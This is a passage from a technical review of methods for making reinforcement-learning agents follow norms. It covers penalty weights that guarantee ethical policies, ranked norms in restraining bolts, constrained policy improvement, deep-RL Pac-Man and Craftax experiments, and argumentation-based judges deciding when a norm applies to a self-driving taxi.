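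The same goes for norms that follow from other norms. In the 2022 version of the environmentally friendly merchant, a rule allowed the merchant to cut wood from a tree whenever it was allowed to pick wood up, and the prover derived the second permission from the first. With a bolt, the programmer has to work out when each permission holds, write a separate exception for it, and recheck all the exceptions whenever the original rule changes.

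A program could do some of this reasoning by applying the constitutive norms to each state and action and adding "negotiating" as a label for the automata to read. A formula could then refer to negotiating directly, and a new way of negotiating would require changing only the labels. But the automata still could not derive one obligation or permission from another, or decide which of two conflicting norms prevails. When norms conflict, the agent only weighs one penalty against the other.

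## How large must the penalties be, and can priorities between norms be guaranteed?

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The first earns a reward of 10 but violates a norm once, while the second earns 7 and complies. With a penalty r for each violation, the first policy earns 10 − r, so any penalty above 3 makes the compliant policy optimal.

If another policy earns 20 and violates the norm four times, a penalty of 3.1 leaves it worth 20 − 12.4 = 7.6, which is more than the compliant policy's 7. The penalty must now exceed (20 − 7)/4 = 3.25. In general, it must exceed the highest ratio of extra reward to extra violations among the non-compliant policies. Rewards and violations are both measured as expected discounted totals, and the penalty must be high enough for every state where the agent might start.

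### The smallest weight that works

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar turned this calculation into a general method in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). Their agent has a task reward and two ethical rewards, one that penalizes violations of norms and one that rewards praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on both ethical rewards. The designer multiplies both ethical rewards by the same weight w and adds them to the task reward.

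They proved that if at least one ethical policy exists, some weight w makes every optimal policy ethical. These policies also earn as much task reward as any ethical policy can. The proof takes each unethical policy in turn and raises w until an ethical policy beats it. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these values of w is the largest, and it is enough for all of them.

Their example is a small game in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it at a neighbour, move it without hitting anyone, or push it to a bin. Three policies matter:

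| Policy | Task reward | Penalties | Praise | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the neighbour | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Get past without hitting the neighbour | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

A weight of 0.71 is therefore enough, and an agent trained with Q-learning in this environment learned to use the bin.

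There are reasons to keep the weight small. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later assumed that the designer gives something up to provide incentives, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes the aim as interfering as little as possible with the agent's learning. But a minimal weight leaves little margin for error. At w = 0.71, using the bin is worth 2.294 and merely sparing the neighbour is worth 2.27, so an agent whose value estimates are off by a few hundredths could choose wrongly.

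### Convex hull value iteration

The difficult part is finding the policies to compare. With four actions in each of ten states, there are more than a million deterministic policies. Most of them are not optimal for any choice of weights. Those that are optimal for some choice of weights form the convex hull. In the garbage game, if we consider only positive values of w, the convex hull contains just the three policies in the table.

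The usual way to compute the hull is convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan, in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and repeatedly replaces it with the value of the best available action. The convex hull version stores a set of vectors for each state, where each vector might give a task reward and a number of violations. One update of a state works as follows:

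1. For each action, take the vectors stored for every state it might lead to, and multiply them by the discount factor and the probability of reaching that state.
2. Add these up across the possible next states, in every combination.
3. Add the action's immediate rewards.
4. Pool the results for all the actions, and delete every vector that no choice of weights would make the best.

Step 4 can delete policies that are sensible compromises. Suppose a third policy joins the original two, earning 8 and violating the norm in half of all runs. It beats the compliant policy only if the penalty is below 2, and it beats the policy that always violates only if the penalty is above 4. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so none will produce this policy. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes more generally that trying different weights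 can only find policies on the hull.

The same paper warns that expected values can't distinguish compliance in each run from compliance on average. For example, an agent that violates a norm once in every run has the same expected number of violations as one that violates it ten times in every tenth run. With a fixed penalty per violation and no discounting, they also lose the same reward on average, although people might judge them very differently.

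Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities. Anyone who has them and has computed the hull can already work out the best policy without training an agent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, however, take the position of someone who designs an environment for a learning agent. The designer does the computation once, and the agent then needs only a basic learning method and the adjusted rewards.

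### Several ranked values

One weight is enough when all ethical considerations count equally. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several moral values in a strict order of priority. They treat the agent's own task as a value called "achievement" and show that a simulated car's behaviour depends on how its designer ranks safety, comfort and achievement.

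The theory appeared earlier in a workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), which doesn't allow achievement to rank first. The paper proves that for any finite environment and any lexicographic ordering, there are positive weights under which the optimal policies are the best ones according to the ordering. The weights can be built from the bottom of the ranking upwards. For the two lowest values, the calculation with extra reward and extra violations gives a large enough weight for the higher one. The weighted sum of these two values is then treated as a single value, and the same calculation gives a weight for the next value up.

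The weights needn't be far apart. In one example, an agent has four actions and three ranked values. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 put the actions in the right order, but so do weights of 4, 3 and 1. Three equal weights would be enough if the only aim were to make the best action optimal, because that action has the highest unweighted total (15, against 10 for the runner-up).

In the car example, a car drives through a small grid with some bumpy cells and two pedestrians who move partly at random. It receives 14 for reaching its destination, −1 at other steps, and −10 for hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bumpy cell. With safety ranked first and comfort second, the method found 14 policies on the relevant part of the hull. The best one avoids all pedestrians and bumps but lowers the car's own reward from 10 to 6.

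The computing time rises steeply with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it on artificial grids with one dimension for each value and seven cells along each dimension:

| Values | States | Average time for the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Once the hull was known, picking the best policy and finding the weights together took about a hundredth of a second or less. Changing the ranking therefore takes little extra computation, because the same hull contains the best policy for every possible ranking.

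### Ordered normative restraining bolts

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues adapted the work on ranked values to compute the penalties in a normative restraining bolt. They had previously found these penalties by trial and error. In an ordered normative restraining bolt, the user supplies and ranks the violation specifications but does not choose the penalties.

Each norm becomes a separate objective. Let Rᵢ be 1 at any step where the agent breaks norm i and 0 otherwise. The agent then has a vector of rewards and a vector of weights:

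R⃗ = [−R₁, …, −R_N, R] and w = [r₁, …, r_N, 1]

Here R is the task reward and rᵢ is the penalty for norm i. The weighted sum equals the reward an ordinary restraining bolt gives. But keeping the terms separate lets the agent learn a Q-function for each norm, which estimates how often it will break that norm in future.

Sometimes no ranking is needed. Let Qᵢ be the optimal Q-function for norm i alone. Neufeld and colleagues give this condition for complying with all the norms at once:

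for every state s, some action a maximizes Qᵢ(s, a) for all i

If this condition holds, the agent can take such an action in each state, and the resulting policy has the lowest possible expected discounted number of violations of each norm, though that number may be above zero if some violations are unavoidable. The condition fails for a merchant that must reach the market before sunset and also stay out of danger, because it can't leave home without crossing a dangerous area.

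In such cases the ranking is lexicographic, so expected violations of a lower norm matter only when comparing policies that tie on every higher one. Neufeld and colleagues call the best policy under this ranking a prioritized compliance policy. They proved that one always exists, even if the norms conflict.

To find penalties that produce such a policy, a program computes the part P of the convex hull that belongs to positive penalties, selects the best policy π* by the ranking, and solves a linear program. This is a standard type of problem in which a solver minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities:

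- **Minimize** r₁ + … + r_N
- **subject to** w · V^π*(s) ≥ w · V^π(s) + ε, for every other policy π in P and every state s,
- **and** rᵢ > 0 for every norm i.

V^π(s) is the vector of expected totals when the agent follows π from s, with one entry for each norm and one for the task. The inequality therefore requires π* to outperform every competing policy by at least a small margin ε. Neufeld and colleagues proved that any policy optimal under the resulting penalties is a prioritized compliance policy.

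So priorities can be guaranteed, but only for an agent that has learned an optimal policy. In practice, Neufeld and colleagues also check the inequality only in states where a run can begin. This is enough as long as the agent follows its optimal policy, but if an error takes it to a state it would never reach under that policy, the penalties there may be too low.

### Three merchants with computed penalties

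Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on the Travelling Merchant:

| Norms | Computed penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked higher); stay out of danger (ranked lower) | 15.5; 57.5 | It crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived in time |
| Stay out of danger; unload if attacked there | 2.9; 67.7 | It unloaded in the first dangerous area and avoided the second |
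| Don't extract wood from trees; an exception for a merchant without wood, starting after 15 steps | 88.1; −88.1 (a reward) | It passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then stopped |

The merchant trained for 10,000 episodes in the first study and 5,000 in the others. The second study uses the pacifist norms from 2024, for which Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties to 5 and 120 by hand. The computed minimums are a little over half as large. The ranking makes no difference in that study because the two norms don't conflict. As in 2024, the results are single routes on a small map.

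### Why a weight is not a rank

In the first study, the higher-ranked norm has a much smaller penalty than the lower-ranked one. Neufeld and colleagues give no reason for this, but a simplified version of the merchant's choice, with made-up task rewards, shows how it can happen. Being late for the market costs r₁, and each dangerous area costs r₂:

| Policy | Task reward | Times late | Dangerous areas | Total at r₁ = 10.2, r₂ = 50.1 |
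|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 | −10.2 |
| Take the poorer route | 40 | 0 | 1 | −10.1 |
| Take the richer route | 90 | 0 | 2 | −10.2 |

The ranking favours the poorer route, which is on time and crosses only one dangerous area. This route beats the richer one only if 40 − r₂ > 90 − 2r₂, so r₂ must be above 50. It beats staying near home only if 40 − r₂ > −r₁, so r₁ must be above r₂ − 40, which is just over 10 when r₂ is just over 50. The table uses the solution to the linear program for ε = 0.1.

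The danger penalty must be large enough to cancel the 50 points that the richer route adds. The lateness penalty can be small because the merchant already gets 40 points for reaching the market. A penalty's size therefore reflects how much extra incentive a norm needs, given the other rewards and penalties, and is a poor guide to the norm's importance. Similarly, in the 2023 car example, safety ranked above comfort but received a lower weight (0.55 against 0.75).

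The same norm can also need very different penalties in different settings. The ban on danger has a penalty of 57.5 in the first merchant study and only 2.9 in the second. This is probably because a merchant that enters a dangerous area in the second study must also give up its goods or incur a further penalty of 67.7, so it has little to gain.

A designer who is unsure how large a penalty to set can choose a larger one if there is only one norm, but with several norms, raising one penalty can make the agent break a higher-ranked norm. If the danger penalty in the example is doubled to about 100 and the other is left at 10.2, the poorer route is worth −60 and staying near home is still worth −10.2, so the merchant stays near home and breaks the higher-ranked norm. A safer way to allow for learning errors is to solve the program again with a larger ε. With ε = 10, the penalties become 30 and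 60, and the right policy scores 10 points more than the next best instead of 0.1.

### Cost and changes in the norms

The penalties need to be computed only once, before training. For the first merchant study, computing the two penalties took about two and a half hours on one core of a server processor. The computations for the other two studies were quick enough for an ordinary laptop processor. In the worst case, the hull contains as many policies as there are ways of assigning an action to every state, and the states include those of the automata that track the norms. Neufeld and colleagues call the computational demands "steep" and list reducing them as future work.

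Having a separate Q-function for each norm lets a user switch norms off and on without retraining the agent from scratch. The agent picks the action that maximizes

Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ f(i, t) Qᵢ(s, a)

where Qᵢ is never positive because it counts violations with a minus sign, and f(i, t) is 1 if norm i is in force at time t and 0 otherwise. In the third merchant study, f kept the exception for extracting wood at 0 for the first 15 steps. Suspending or restoring a norm may require solving the linear program again, since the other penalties may have to change, but the expensive hull computation doesn't have to be repeated. A completely new norm still needs its own Q-function.

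Suspension has a further limit, which Neufeld and colleagues don't discuss. Q-values estimate the return from taking an action and then following the learned policy, which obeyed the suspended norm. Suppose a car has learned to avoid a private road that takes two steps to drive through, and the ban is then lifted. The stored value of turning into the road is based on the car reversing out at the next step, as it would under the old policy, so the shortcut looks worthless and the car may never use it. This problem didn't arise in the merchant study because taking wood from a tree needs only one action.

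### A constraint instead of a penalty

Penalties make compliance one term in the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead keeps the norm out of the reward and searches for the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy the norm.

Its logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, belongs to a family known as stit logics, short for "sees to it that". An agent ought to see to it that something holds if it holds whenever the agent acts optimally. An action is optimal if no other has a higher expected utility, and the utility of an action K at a moment m depends on the best choices that will be available afterwards:

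Q(K) = Σ P(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

The sum is over the moments m′ that K might lead to, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available there. Duties therefore depend on expected outcomes, so an agent may have done its duty even if the result is bad by chance.

The utility that defines the duties is separate from the agent's task reward. Nobody has to write this utility down, because the user states the duty directly as a formula in probabilistic temporal logic. For example, P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal) means that with probability at least 0.85, the agent reaches its goal without entering a hazard first. The paper's motivating case is a home-care robot that should normally serve breakfast after the shower and give medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. Designing a numerical reward that balances such expectations is error-prone.

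A probability threshold is easier to interpret than a penalty of 57.5, and engineers can often derive one from the failure rates of a system's components. However, the agent gains nothing by doing better than the threshold, so if hazardous actions earn high rewards, the best policy may use the full 15% allowance. If no policy reaches 0.85, the search has no acceptable policy to start from, whereas a ranked bolt would still produce the policy with the fewest violations.

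The algorithm needs a model of the environment and works as follows:

1. Find a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. Compute the expected reward from each state under this policy, and the probability that the formula will hold.
3. In each state, keep the actions for which that probability stays at or above the threshold. (If the goal is out of reach anyway, keep all actions.)
4. Switch to the kept action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
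5. Repeat until nothing changes.

As written, step 3 tests the probability from the state where the action changes, but the duty covers the whole run from the start, so a change can pass the test and still violate the duty. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. The robot's first move takes it to a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails, and from the junction it is certain to reach its goal. Switching to a higher-reward route from the junction that succeeds with probability 0.9 passes the test, but the robot's overall chance of reaching its goal falls to 0.81. Recomputing the probability from the start before accepting each change would fix this. In the experiments, the evaluation included a check that the final policy satisfied the formula.

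Even when the constraint holds, the algorithm guarantees only a local maximum, meaning that no change to a single state's action would improve the policy without breaking the constraint. Without constraints, single changes are enough to reach the best policy. With constraints, an improvement may need two changes at once. For example, a robot must reach its goal and can go east or west:

- East leads to the goal and earns 10.
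- West leads to a second choice, between the goal for 30 and a pit for 50.

Suppose the starting policy is to go east, and to choose the pit if the robot is ever in the west. Going west is then forbidden, because it would end in the pit. The algorithm won't change the choice in the west, since the goal earns less than the pit there. The robot keeps earning 10, although it could go west to the goal and earn 30.

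In a test on a grid with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best policy that satisfied the formula was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices among the allowed actions can help it escape a worse policy like this one, but too many keep it from settling on any policy. With the hazard formula above, the number of runs that found the best policy peaked at 42 of 100, when 40% of the choices were random. These runs could be counted only because the grid was small enough to find the best policy by trying every one.

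## Do these methods work with neural networks and large state spaces?

Most of the learning methods so far store Q-values in a table, with one entry for each action in each state. The smaller of the two main Pac-Man mazes has 55 food pellets, each either eaten or not, which gives 2⁵⁵ (about 36 quadrillion) combinations before counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. No agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. A table also treats every state separately, so an agent that has learned to avoid a scared ghost with 30 pellets left has to learn this again for the same scene with 29.

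Computing exact penalties becomes impractical even sooner, because the convex hull grows quickly. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms on the merchant's small map.

A neural network replaces the table by computing Q-values from a description of the state. Adjusting the network after one move also changes its estimates for similar states, so the agent needs far less experience. But an adjustment that is right for one state can be wrong for another, which makes training less stable.

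### Strict ranking with a neural network

In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schiehl (2023) trained a network that estimates two Q-values for each action, one for the norms and one for the game. The normative supervisor gives a penalty of −1 for each violation. The agent keeps the actions whose norm value is within a small tolerance of the best, and picks among them by game score.

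This worked very well in the five-by-three maze. After 9,000 training games, the agent ate no ghosts in 1,000 test games and won 98.7% of them. An agent using Neufeld's combination of training and filtering had won 86.3% after the same amount of training.

In the 20-by-11 maze, the agent won only 3% of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. A network trained on the score alone won 17.1% and ate 1,080, so the norms didn't reduce the number of ghosts eaten. Much of the trouble was probably in learning Pac-Man itself, since the score-only network won just 68.2% even after 54,000 training games. Schiehl thought a different network design or different settings might work, but he couldn't try many. Calling the theorem prover after every move made training slow. Training and testing the norm-following agent took about a day, compared with under two hours for the score-only network.

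### Restraining bolts for neural networks

Normative restraining bolts don't need a theorem prover during training, because small automata detect norm violations. In July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues adapted the bolts to neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*.

Their network receives the current state of each automaton and a description of the game, which is either a list of 83 features, such as the score and the location of the nearest food, or an image of the screen. Each automaton state has its own input, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Ten automata with two states each therefore add only 20 inputs, whereas each automaton could double the size of a table.

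One of the two standard learning algorithms used was a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. It learns from randomly chosen past moves because the latest moves resemble each other, and learning only from them would make training unstable.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action. It raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the probabilities.

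In both cases, the agent learns from a single reward, the game score minus the penalties, so standard software can train it. However, the agent no longer has the separate Q-function for each norm that let a user of the 2025 method switch a norm off without retraining.

The tests used the maze with 55 pellets. Besides the vegan and vegetarian rules, there were two new norms:

- The "hungry" norm obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
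- The "penalty" norm obliges Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation when combined with the vegan rule.

The hungry norm conflicts with the vegan rule and ranks above it.

### Why a strict ranking fails under uncertainty

Neufeld and colleagues argue against strict priorities with the example of a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Only staying in the garage carries no risk of a collision. Under a lexicographic ordering, nothing ranked lower can justify even a tiny increase in that risk, so the car never leaves. Under strict ranking, Neufeld's Pac-Man had already behaved in much the same way, standing still at its starting point.

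They therefore replaced the strict ranking with a score for each policy:

ζ = E[G / G_max] + Σ b^w(i) · E[1 − vᵢ / v_max]

The first term is the average game score as a share of the highest possible score. In the second, vᵢ is the number of times Pac-Man breaks norm i in a game and v_max is the highest possible number, so the second term is 1 when Pac-Man breaks no norms. The rank w(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank.

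The parameter b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. At b = 1, all norms count equally. If b is large enough, the formula reproduces the lexicographic ordering.

Suppose the hungry norm has rank 2 and the vegan rule rank 1, and Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts. The table compares two made-up policies, leaving out the game score, which can add at most 1:

| Policy | Games in which it breaks the hungry norm | Ghosts eaten per game | Norm score at b = 10 | Norm score at b = 100 |
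|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1 | 96 + 7.5 = 103.5 | 9,600 + 75 = 9,675 |
| B | 3% | 3 | 97 + 2.5 = 99.5 | 9,700 + 25 = 9,725 |

Policy A is better at b = 10 because it eats far fewer ghosts and does only slightly worse on the hungry norm, but policy B is better at b = 100.

The formula reintroduces an exchange rate between norms, which a strict ranking avoids. At b = 10, breaking the hungry norm in one more game out of 100 is as bad as eating an extra 0.4 ghosts in every game. For the car, someone would have to decide how many minor offences are as bad as a given risk of collision.

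Neufeld and colleagues tested how much b matters with the hungry and vegetarian norms by working out which of their already trained policies would score best at each value of b. Raising b only marginally improved results on the hungry norm but considerably increased violations of the lower-ranked vegetarian norm, so a strict ranking would be a poor trade-off in this case.

### Searching for the penalties

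The agent never receives ζ during training. It learns from the penalties, as with any restraining bolt, and ζ is used only to compare the policies that different penalties produce.

For each set of norms, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, using earlier results to choose the next one. Each trial trained five policies, ran each policy for 1,000 games and computed ζ at b = 10. For the vegan rule, the search selected a penalty of 1,637, more than eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth.

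Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. A full search with training runs of that length takes about 2,500 core-hours, although some trials can run in parallel.

As a check, they also ran the search on the merchant's map, for which they had computed exact penalties in 2025. The search found different penalties, but the merchant learned the same policy.

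### Results with game features

The table shows the main results, averaged over 20 newly trained policies that each played 10,000 games. "Forbidden ghosts" are ghosts of either colour, except under the vegetarian rule, where only orange ones count.

| Norms | Algorithm | Games in which it broke the hungry norm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
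| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% | 856 |
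| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

Under the vegan rule, Pac-Man ate a ghost in fewer than one game in 100, compared with almost four ghosts per game without norms. The average score fell sharply, mainly because ghosts are worth so much. The highest possible score is 1,795 with all four ghosts and 995 without any. The vegan DQN agent reached 87% of its maximum, compared with 83% for the agent without norms. The missing ghosts lowered the average score by about 740 points, but the vegan agent regained about 90 points by winning more often.

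PPO did worse under the vegetarian rule than its low violation rate suggests. It ate an average of only 0.73 permitted blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart, and so avoided both.

### When the norms conflict

With both the hungry and vegan norms in force, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost, early on. PPO came close. It broke the hungry norm in about 4% of games, and it ate 1.03 ghosts per game and more than one in 5.6% of games.

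DQN won only 18% of games. It broke the hungry norm in about 41% and ate a ghost in at most 9%, so in about half of all games it did neither. Its score in those games must have stayed below 100, the point by which the norm requires it to have eaten a ghost. We can't tell from the averages whether DQN learned to stall or lost early.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the search used PPO to choose these penalties. But DQN also did much worse in earlier runs with penalties set by hand. Surprisingly, it improved a lot when the penalty norm was added, even though adding this norm doesn't remove the original conflict. The penalties for the two sets of norms came from separate searches, which may explain the difference.

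Another result suggests that the search for penalties is unreliable. With the hungry and vegetarian norms, which Pac-Man can satisfy together by eating a blue ghost first, DQN broke the hungry norm in 17% of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. A different set of penalties cut these figures to 8% and 0.05. The original penalties had looked best in the search, but five policies per trial may be too few to distinguish good penalties from ones that did well by chance.

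The contrary-to-duty obligation caused few problems. PPO failed to stop after eating a ghost about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN never failed.

### Learning from images

For the image version, the program converted the screen to greyscale, shrank it and combined two consecutive frames so that the network could detect movement. Neufeld and colleagues report results only for DQN:

| Norms | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
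|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 0.001 | 88.1% | 837 |
| Vegetarian | 0.10 | 89.8% | 1,176 |
| Hungry | 0.14 | 65.2% | 1,260 |

The vegan agent did as well as the agents that used features. The vegetarian agent ate about twice as many orange ghosts as its counterpart, because scared ghosts turn so pale that their colours are hard to distinguish. The best hungry policy broke its norm in 7.4% of games and won 85.8%, so the average does not show the large differences between training runs.

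Training failed on all combinations that include the hungry norm. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100, long after the missed opportunity, while the penalty for eating one is immediate. The network didn't learn to associate the late penalty with the missed opportunity.

Even here, the automata get their facts directly from the game, not from the image. The agent had to interpret the image well enough to play, but the experiments did not test whether a program could detect violations from it.

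### Comparison with earlier methods

Neufeld and colleagues compared their agents with two planning methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL. They took the figures for these methods from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues.

| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
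| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolts clearly do best under the vegan rule. Under the vegetarian rule, DQN has a higher score than OFTEN-DEEPRL but more violations, and PPO has slightly fewer violations but a much lower score.

Training the bolts took more games, but each step was faster because it involved no planning. Unlike the planning methods, which cover only norms that apply at every step, the bolts can handle deadlines and need no model of the environment. But Adam and Eiter's policy fixes can enforce a new norm immediately, while a bolt would need a new search and new training.

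### What the search gives up

Any optimal policy under the exact penalties of 2025 provably follows the ranking of the norms. Searched penalties lack such a proof, because the search tries only some of the possible penalties and tests each on a sample of games. Penalties tuned by hand have the same problem. As AIhub explains, they don't guarantee that even an optimal policy minimizes violations. Even with a guarantee, a network may not learn an optimal policy. DQN and PPO behaved completely differently with the same penalties for the hungry and vegan norms.

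The score ζ is also based on averages, so it can hide a few very bad games. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* measures this problem in Craftax, a survival game with a far larger world than Pac-Man's. One rule forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are an easy source of food. The table compares three agents with similar average rewards:

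| Training method | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty per kill | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Penalty adjusted in training to keep the average at 0.5 kills per game | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Rewards count only while the current game has at most one kill | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The fixed-penalty agent also killed almost twice as often on average, which explains part of its poor result. The other two agents had nearly the same average, but the one trained on averages killed more than once about three times as often. The gap was wider under a rule against cutting too much wood, which the agent trained on averages broke in 55% of games and the other agent in 10%, although one training run in that test collapsed.

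## Who or what decides whether a norm is in force?

The methods so far start from a single list of norms, with the exceptions and priorities already settled. But the people affected by an agent often disagree about the exceptions. A taxi company may want its taxis to stop on the road to pick up customers, while the police may want them to use a car park if there is one nearby. Someone could merge these views into one list, but would have to settle every disagreement in advance.

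In his March 2026 thesis, Alcaraz gives each stakeholder an "avatar", a model of that stakeholder's arguments about when a norm applies. A component called the judge combines these arguments to determine whether the norm is in force in the current situation. The system, π-NoCCHIO, adapts an earlier one named after Jiminy Cricket.

Alcaraz rejects a simpler scheme, in which stakeholders reach separate verdicts and then vote, because a stakeholder with a relevant argument couldn't use it to change the others' verdicts.

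### Arguments and attacks

The judge uses an argumentation framework, a structure that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. There are several ways to decide which arguments to accept. Alcaraz recommends the most cautious, which works as follows:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
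3. Ignore the rejected arguments from now on, and repeat until nothing changes.

An argument can survive an attack if an accepted argument defeats the attacker. Two arguments that attack each other stay undecided unless a third argument defeats one of them.

π-NoCCHIO treats a norm as an argument. Exceptions attack the norm, and objections attack the exceptions. The norm is in force if the judge accepts it.

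Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. There is little traffic. One norm forbids speeding, and another forbids stopping on the road. The facts activate four other arguments:

| Fact | Argument | Whose argument? | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars nearby | "No traffic" | Taxi company | The ban on speeding |
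| The taxi is in a city | "No exceptions in cities" | Police | "No traffic" |
| The vehicle is a taxi | "It's a taxi" | Taxi company | The ban on stopping |
| There are at least 10 free parking spaces within 40 metres | "Parking nearby" | Police | "It's a taxi" |

Nothing attacks "no exceptions in cities", so the judge accepts it and rejects "no traffic". The ban on speeding then has no attackers left and is in force. The taxi is standing still, so it hasn't violated the ban. On an empty road outside the city, the judge would accept "no traffic" and the ban would not be in force, provided that no other objection applied.

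The ban on stopping again stays in force because "parking nearby" defeats "it's a taxi". This time the taxi has stopped, so the judge records a violation.

If the norm remains undecided, the judge uses a ranking of the stakeholders. When two arguments attack each other, it keeps only the attack made by the argument whose backer ranks higher. If the norm is still undecided, it counts as not in force, so the agent doesn't have to follow it.

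The method makes disagreements easy to inspect, but it doesn't measure how good an argument is. If the taxi company adds a weak excuse for speeding and nobody has thought of a reply, the excuse defeats the ban. Someone also has to choose the stakeholders and rank them. Alcaraz calls his way of exchanging arguments "pretty naive" and suggests replacing it with a more strategic form of debate.

### How the verdicts enter training

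After each move, the judge checks every norm in the state the agent has reached. It assigns −1 to each violated norm and 0 to the others, then adds up the values. The agent then learns as in norm-guided reinforcement learning, with a Q-function for violations, Q_V, that takes priority over the one for the task, Q_R.

Suppose the taxi sees a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. There is parking nearby, so it may not stop on the road. Alcaraz gives these illustrative values:

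| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | −1 | 100 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | −1 | 80 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h, the more rewarding of the two legal options.

Alcaraz's earlier framework, *AJAR* (2023), combined the judges' moral scores with the task reward and applied this to energy distribution. For norms, he ranks the two instead. For tasks that end, he also recommends not discounting future violations, so that the agent doesn't postpone them.

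The avatars don't have to estimate risks, because the judge evaluates only what has happened and the agent learns the probabilities through Q_V. The avatars are also unnecessary after training, so the operator can remove them, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. The operator can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms were in force.

### Treating nearly equal values as ties

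Strict ranking considers task performance only among actions that tie on compliance, but learned values rarely tie exactly. Two equally compliant actions may have estimates that differ by 0.001 because training hasn't fully converged. The agent then discards the action with the lower estimate, even if it is much better for the task.

Alcaraz's δ-lexicographic selection keeps every action whose Q_V is within a margin δ of the best. His example has three actions:

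| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under the strict rule, the agent chooses a. With δ = 0.3, it keeps a and c, and chooses c because it has the higher task reward. The margin can also be a percentage of the gap between the best and worst Q_V. At 10%, the cut-off here would be −0.1, so only a would remain.

The rule treats estimation errors and real risks the same way. Choosing c adds an expected 0.2 violations, which is more than a rounding problem. The margin also applies at every step, so an agent that accepts this much extra risk in each of ten decisions will commit two more violations on average. If δ is larger than the very small value needed to allow for imprecise estimates, it lets the agent break norms occasionally.

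### The taxi experiments

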